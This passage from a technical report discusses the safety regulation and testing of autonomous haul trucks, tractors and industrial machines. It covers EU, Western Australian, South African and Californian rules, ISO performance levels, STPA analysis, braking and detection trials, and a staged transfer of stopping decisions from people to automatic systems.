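An old machine can come under the new rules if someone modifies it substantially, because that person then takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that change the safety control system or new measures for stability or strength. Fitting a driverless kit to a manned truck would probably qualify, but installing an update the manufacturer planned would not.

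The European Union amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 because a camera system that detects people could have fallen under both that regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The detailed requirements for such systems will now move into the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission must write them in time to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, according to the wording reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

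A paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the amendment did not change the January 2027 date. The general safety requirements may therefore apply for about a year and a half without the specific ones for AI. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

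Official guidance is also late. Safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need an independent assessment. It is debatable whether that includes a detector that was trained on example images in the factory and has not changed since. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the group drafting the official guide had not fully approved its chapter on AI safety functions by October 2026, and that its notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished in November. A buyer should ask whether the manufacturer treated such a detector as needing independent assessment, and get the answer in writing.

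### Rules in Western Australia, South Africa, California and Germany

Under the Western Australian Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, an autonomous mining operation should be at least as safe as a manned one could reasonably be, even when it loses contact with the control system. Mines must report a truck that moves without the all-clear, but need not report one that fails to start. A court may use the code to decide what precautions were reasonable, although a mine can comply by another method that is at least as safe.

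The code dates from 2015 and is partly out of date. It lists the ISO 17757 standard as still under development and excludes remote operations centres, where many controllers now work. In February 2025 the regulator's web page for the code still cited the 1994 mining safety Act, although the state had issued new mining regulations in 2022. Those regulations require each mine to have a safety management system, according to Mining Magazine's *WA launches code of practice for mine safety* (2022). A newer code on mine roads and traffic is approved under the current Act, according to Inside State Government's *New Code of Practice released for WA mining sector safety*. A mine should use the 2015 code as a checklist and take its legal duties from the newer rules.

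South Africa goes furthest in taking the final decision to stop away from drivers. Its mine regulations for vehicles that do not run on rails require underground diesel vehicles to detect pedestrians and warn both them and the driver. If nobody acts, the vehicle must slow to a safe speed and then brake without human intervention. In open pits with a significant risk of collision, diesel vehicles must respond to one another in the same way. The government postponed the slowing and braking clauses when it issued the rules in 2015, and brought them into force in December 2022. These clauses legally require the level 9 intervention described earlier on manned vehicles.

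California has taken the opposite approach on farms. Its workplace safety rules require an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment when it moves under its own power, with a narrow exception for slow machines guided by a furrow. This requirement puts someone on board but doesn't ensure that they are looking ahead. In 2022 the state's standards board rejected a petition from the tractor maker Monarch to allow driverless operation. A farm should check the current rules before buying a driverless tractor.

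It also keeps people climbing on and off, which causes at least half of the accidents on manually operated farm machines, according to KAN. KAN therefore sees driverless machines as a possible improvement. But EU law treats the driver-assistance systems that KAN found inadequate as optional aids, not as protective devices. KAN also wants the tractor not to move off if its safety system finds the combination of tractor and implement unsafe.

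Anyone assessing a tractor must first find out which EU law applies. The Machinery Regulation excludes agricultural and forestry tractors that come under the tractor regulation, but it covers machinery mounted on them. A sprayer and the tractor carrying it may therefore need separate assessments, even though they move as one machine.

| Place | Who has to comply | Main rule on stopping | Status |
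|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Manufacturers | The machine performs its own safety functions and cannot run without active supervision | Law from 20 January 2027 |
| Western Australia | Mines and system suppliers | Safety at least equal to manned mining, even without communication | Code of practice from 2015, written for an older Act |
| South Africa | Mine employers | Detect, warn, slow and then brake automatically | Braking clauses in force since December 2022 |
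| California | Farm employers | An operator stays at the controls | Board refused a change in 2022 |
| Germany (KAN) | Nobody; it is a position paper | Dependable detection of everyone, including children | Published June 2025 |

### Assigning a performance level

Under ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, an assessor determines the required performance level by judging how badly the hazard could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way.

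| Injury | Exposure | Escape possible | Escape scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious or fatal | Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Serious or fatal | Frequent or long | d | e |

One example is the function that stops a haul truck when it detects a person. Malm and colleagues treat any collision between a large autonomous machine and a person as fatal, so the injury counts as serious.

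The standard's rule of thumb is that people are seldom exposed if they are in danger for no more than a twentieth of the operating time, or 36 minutes in a 12-hour shift, and no more often than once every 15 minutes. If field workers spend three ten-minute periods near the truck's path, the exposure counts as seldom. The times of different people are added together, so if ten workers each spend five minutes there, the exposure counts as frequent.

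The chance of escape depends on the truck's speed. The worker in the earlier example needed 7 s to notice the truck and walk 8 m to safety. A truck at 40 km/h covers the 60 m detection range in 5.4 s, so escape is scarcely possible, and the function needs PL d. With ten workers near the road, it would need PL e. At 20 km/h the truck takes 10.8 s. That might justify PL c, but only if the assessor can assume that the worker notices the truck at once, which would not be safe to assume in a noisy pit at night.

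Each level covers a range of failure rates. At PL d, the stopping function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a fleet of 20 trucks that runs 120,000 hours a year, that means at most about one such failure every eight years. The limit is about one every 83 years at PL e and about one every three years at PL c. A dangerous failure hurts someone only if a person is in the path before anyone finds the fault. These rates do not include cases where a detector with no fault misses a person.

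### Standards for mines, industrial trucks and farms

ISO 17757 covers autonomous machines in mines and earth-moving, and ISO 19014 covers the dependability of their control systems. ISO 3691-4, which draws on ISO 13849-1, is the main standard for driverless industrial trucks in warehouses and factories. For farm machines, ISO 18497 covers automated operation and ISO 25119 covers control systems. ISO 18497 has had four parts since 2024, on design, obstacle protection, operating zones, and verification.

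The mining and farm standards for control systems take account of controllability when grading a function, and this can include help from a driver. Without a driver in the cab, the same function may need a higher grade, so an assessor should reject a certificate that carries over the grade from the manned version. De Koning's Levels of Controllability are an attempt to rate what the machine and a remote supervisor can do instead.

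Meeting an ISO standard gives a legal presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation only after the EU has cited that standard. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), from CECE, the association of European construction equipment makers, reports that in April 2026 officials were checking existing standards for gaps on autonomous behaviour and AI-based safety functions, and planned to cite incomplete ones with restrictions. De Koning thinks the new law has made manufacturers' task harder because it is unclear which standards an automated machine has to meet. A contract should therefore name the edition of each standard and any restriction on it.

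### Finding unsafe interactions with STPA

A performance level deals with parts that fail, so it would not have prevented the boarding incident of 2019 or the ramp collision of October 2018. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), is better suited to such cases.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, showing every command and all the information that comes back. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to end it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a person or a control system might make any of these errors.

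The table applies these questions to the command that holds a truck still.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Requirement to test |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | A worker walks up to a truck that is only in exception mode | Nobody approaches until the truck confirms a hold |
| It does harm | Full braking on a wet ramp | The truck brakes within the available grip |
| It ends in the wrong order | The driver moves off before other trucks can see the vehicle | The brake stays locked until the control system receives its position |
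| It ends too soon | A safety bubble vanishes while someone is on the ladder | Only the person who set the hold can release it |

A hold can also last too long, for example if it keeps a truck in an area where the mine is about to blast.

The diagram is often as useful as the questions. A diagram of the site of the boarding incident would have needed a line from each vehicle's status to the trucks' brakes, and someone drawing that line might have asked who could be standing beside the trucks.

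STPA gives no probabilities. It can also miss whatever the analysts leave off the diagram, so field workers and controllers should help draw it. The Western Australian code suggests several other ways to identify hazards, including hazard and operability studies, but does not mention STPA.

### Trials in bad weather and with lost communication

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code advises mines to commission autonomous machines in a separate area, with written procedures for testing safety systems, performance and integration. Each result should be traceable to the version of the system that produced it. Under the code, each mine decides how many trials to run and how difficult to make them.

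In braking tests, the spread of the results matters as much as the average. Suppose a truck makes 20 stops from 30 km/h on a wet ramp, averaging 28 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. If the distances follow a normal curve, the mine has to allow 34.6 m to be 95% confident of covering 99% of stops. With the same average and spread from only five stops, it would have to allow 39.5 m. More trials can justify a shorter distance. The trucks should be loaded in some trials and empty in others, and the ramp should be as wet as the water cart ever leaves it.

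Detection trials need dummies instead of people, in the postures that KAN lists. The trials should include dust, low sun, rain and a dirty sensor. After 300 trials without a miss, the miss rate is below 1% by the zero-events bound used earlier. A single miss raises that bound to 1.6%, and the team should find the cause of the miss before running more trials to lower the bound.

To test lost communication, the team should cut the link at the worst moments, for example just as a supervisor presses stop or a truck nears an intersection. With a permitted silence of 0.5 s and the delay and braking rate from the worked example, a truck travelling at 40 km/h should stop within 42 m of where it lost contact. The team should then restore the link with an obstacle behind the truck, as at Christmas Creek, and check that the truck stays still.

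A link can also fail partly, and each kind of partial failure needs its own trial. The Western Australian code lists delayed, degraded and misdirected messages as risks, as well as lost ones. A link that drops out for 0.4 s in every second never exceeds a 0.5 s limit on dropouts, but a stop order may still arrive late or not at all. A truck may also be able to receive messages but not send them.

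### Unannounced drills

People respond faster when they expect an alarm, so a scheduled drill makes them look faster than they would be in a real emergency. The code recommends regular emergency drills for everyone on site, followed by a debriefing, but does not say the drills should be unannounced. A mine can add unannounced drills by placing a dummy beside a closed road or sending a simulated alert to a controller during ordinary work. The automatic stop stays on, and one observer knows about the drill and can end it.

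The drill should measure the time from the first sign of danger to the stop command, including the time a call spends waiting. It should also record whether the controller stopped the right machine. Some drills should take place late in a night shift or while a controller is covering for a colleague.

Drills can show that people are too slow, but it is hard to run enough of them to prove that people are dependable enough for a deadly hazard. A site needs 59 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that its supervisors fail less than 5% of the time, which takes 15 weeks at four drills a week. To show with the same confidence that they meet the 0.12% failure limit calculated earlier for potentially fatal dangers, the site would need about 2,500 successful drills in a row, or 12 years at the same pace.

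### Repeating tests after a change

A test result applies only to the software, machine and road tested. The code recommends getting approval before changing the control system's design or settings, then reviewing the change, running acceptance tests and logging what changed. Machines also need testing after they are repaired, upgraded or returned to autonomous service.

The STPA diagram shows which tests to repeat after a change. Repeating all of them every time would be so slow that people would start to skip them. Fitting new brakes requires new stopping trials, and moving a radio mast requires new tests of lost communication along the roads it serves. After an update to the detector, the supplier can first run the new version on recorded sensor data and list every person that the old version detected and the new one missed. Recordings can't show how the truck would have braked, so some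 trials with dummies are still necessary.

Roads change more often than software, so someone should drive each new road before trucks use it. That person should compare the map with the ground, check signs and sight lines, and press a handheld stop button at several points to find where the signal fails.

A change in the work can also raise the required level, even if the truck stays the same. If a mine moves a pump beside a haul road and a crew now spends an hour there each shift, exposure goes from seldom to frequent and the required level rises from d to e.

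### Moving a hazard from human to automatic stopping

The code advises mines to start small and simple and build up gradually. The same approach suits stopping roles, provided that the site moves one hazard at a time:

1. People make the stop, while the control system only records when it would have stopped.
2. The machine stops by itself, and people keep watching for the hazard.
3. People give up watching for it on one road or in good weather.
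4. They give it up everywhere, but keep their emergency stops.

The recording stage suits only hazards that leave a person enough time to react. To test the response to a person ahead of a truck travelling at 40 km/h, the site should start at the second stage, using dummies in an area without people.

Recordings also help to estimate how many hazards both people and the control system missed. Suppose people and the system both detected 198 hazards, people alone detected two and the system alone detected 20. If they miss hazards independently, the number that neither detected is about 2 × 20/198, or 0.2. But dust and darkness affect both cameras and eyes, so the true number may be much higher. The site should also plant some hazards in a closed area, such as a wrong boundary or a conflicting route, and check whether people or the system detect them.

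The evidence should fit the hazard. Before the move begins, people at the site should agree on which signs would lead them to reverse it. Otherwise a manager who has already cut the control room's staff will be judging whether the cut was a mistake.

| Hazard | Evidence before people give up the role | Sign that reverses the move | What the site does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person ahead of a truck | The stop meets its required level; the truck detects dummies in every posture and stops in time on wet roads | One failure to stop for a person or a dummy | Lowers the speed or keeps people off the road |
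| Slippery ramp | Through a wet season, automatic speed limits start at least as early as field reports | A truck slides before the limit starts | Lets field workers set the limit and spaces the trucks out |
| Route that conflicts with a manned vehicle | The system finds every conflict that supervisors find, and all the planted ones | The system releases a conflicting route | Has a supervisor check each route |
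| Wrong boundary | The machine stops for people and cones wherever the map puts the boundary | The machine crosses a marked line | Has someone confirm each boundary on the ground |
| Restart after a tracked vehicle has left | Records show no restart with an untracked person or vehicle nearby | The machine moves without an all-clear | Has a supervisor release every restart |

In the first row, the stopping role does not go back to a supervisor. If a person had too little time to make the decision before the change, they still do, so handing it back would only look cautious. A slower operating mode is a better response, like the restricted modes the code mentions after some less serious events.

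Weaker signs call for an investigation before a reversal. If a fleet averages 20 nuisance stops a week, chance alone will produce 30 or more in about one week out of 46. Two such weeks in a row are unlikely to be chance. Other warning signs are drivers cutting in front of trucks, a rise in overrides, and the departure of the few people who understand the system, which the code lists as a separate risk.

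Reversal also depends on people who can still do the job. The site should therefore keep a few route checks in supervisors' regular drills. If it has to hand the role back, it should run fewer trucks at first. The shift supervisor needs the authority to order that reduction without waiting for a production manager to agree.
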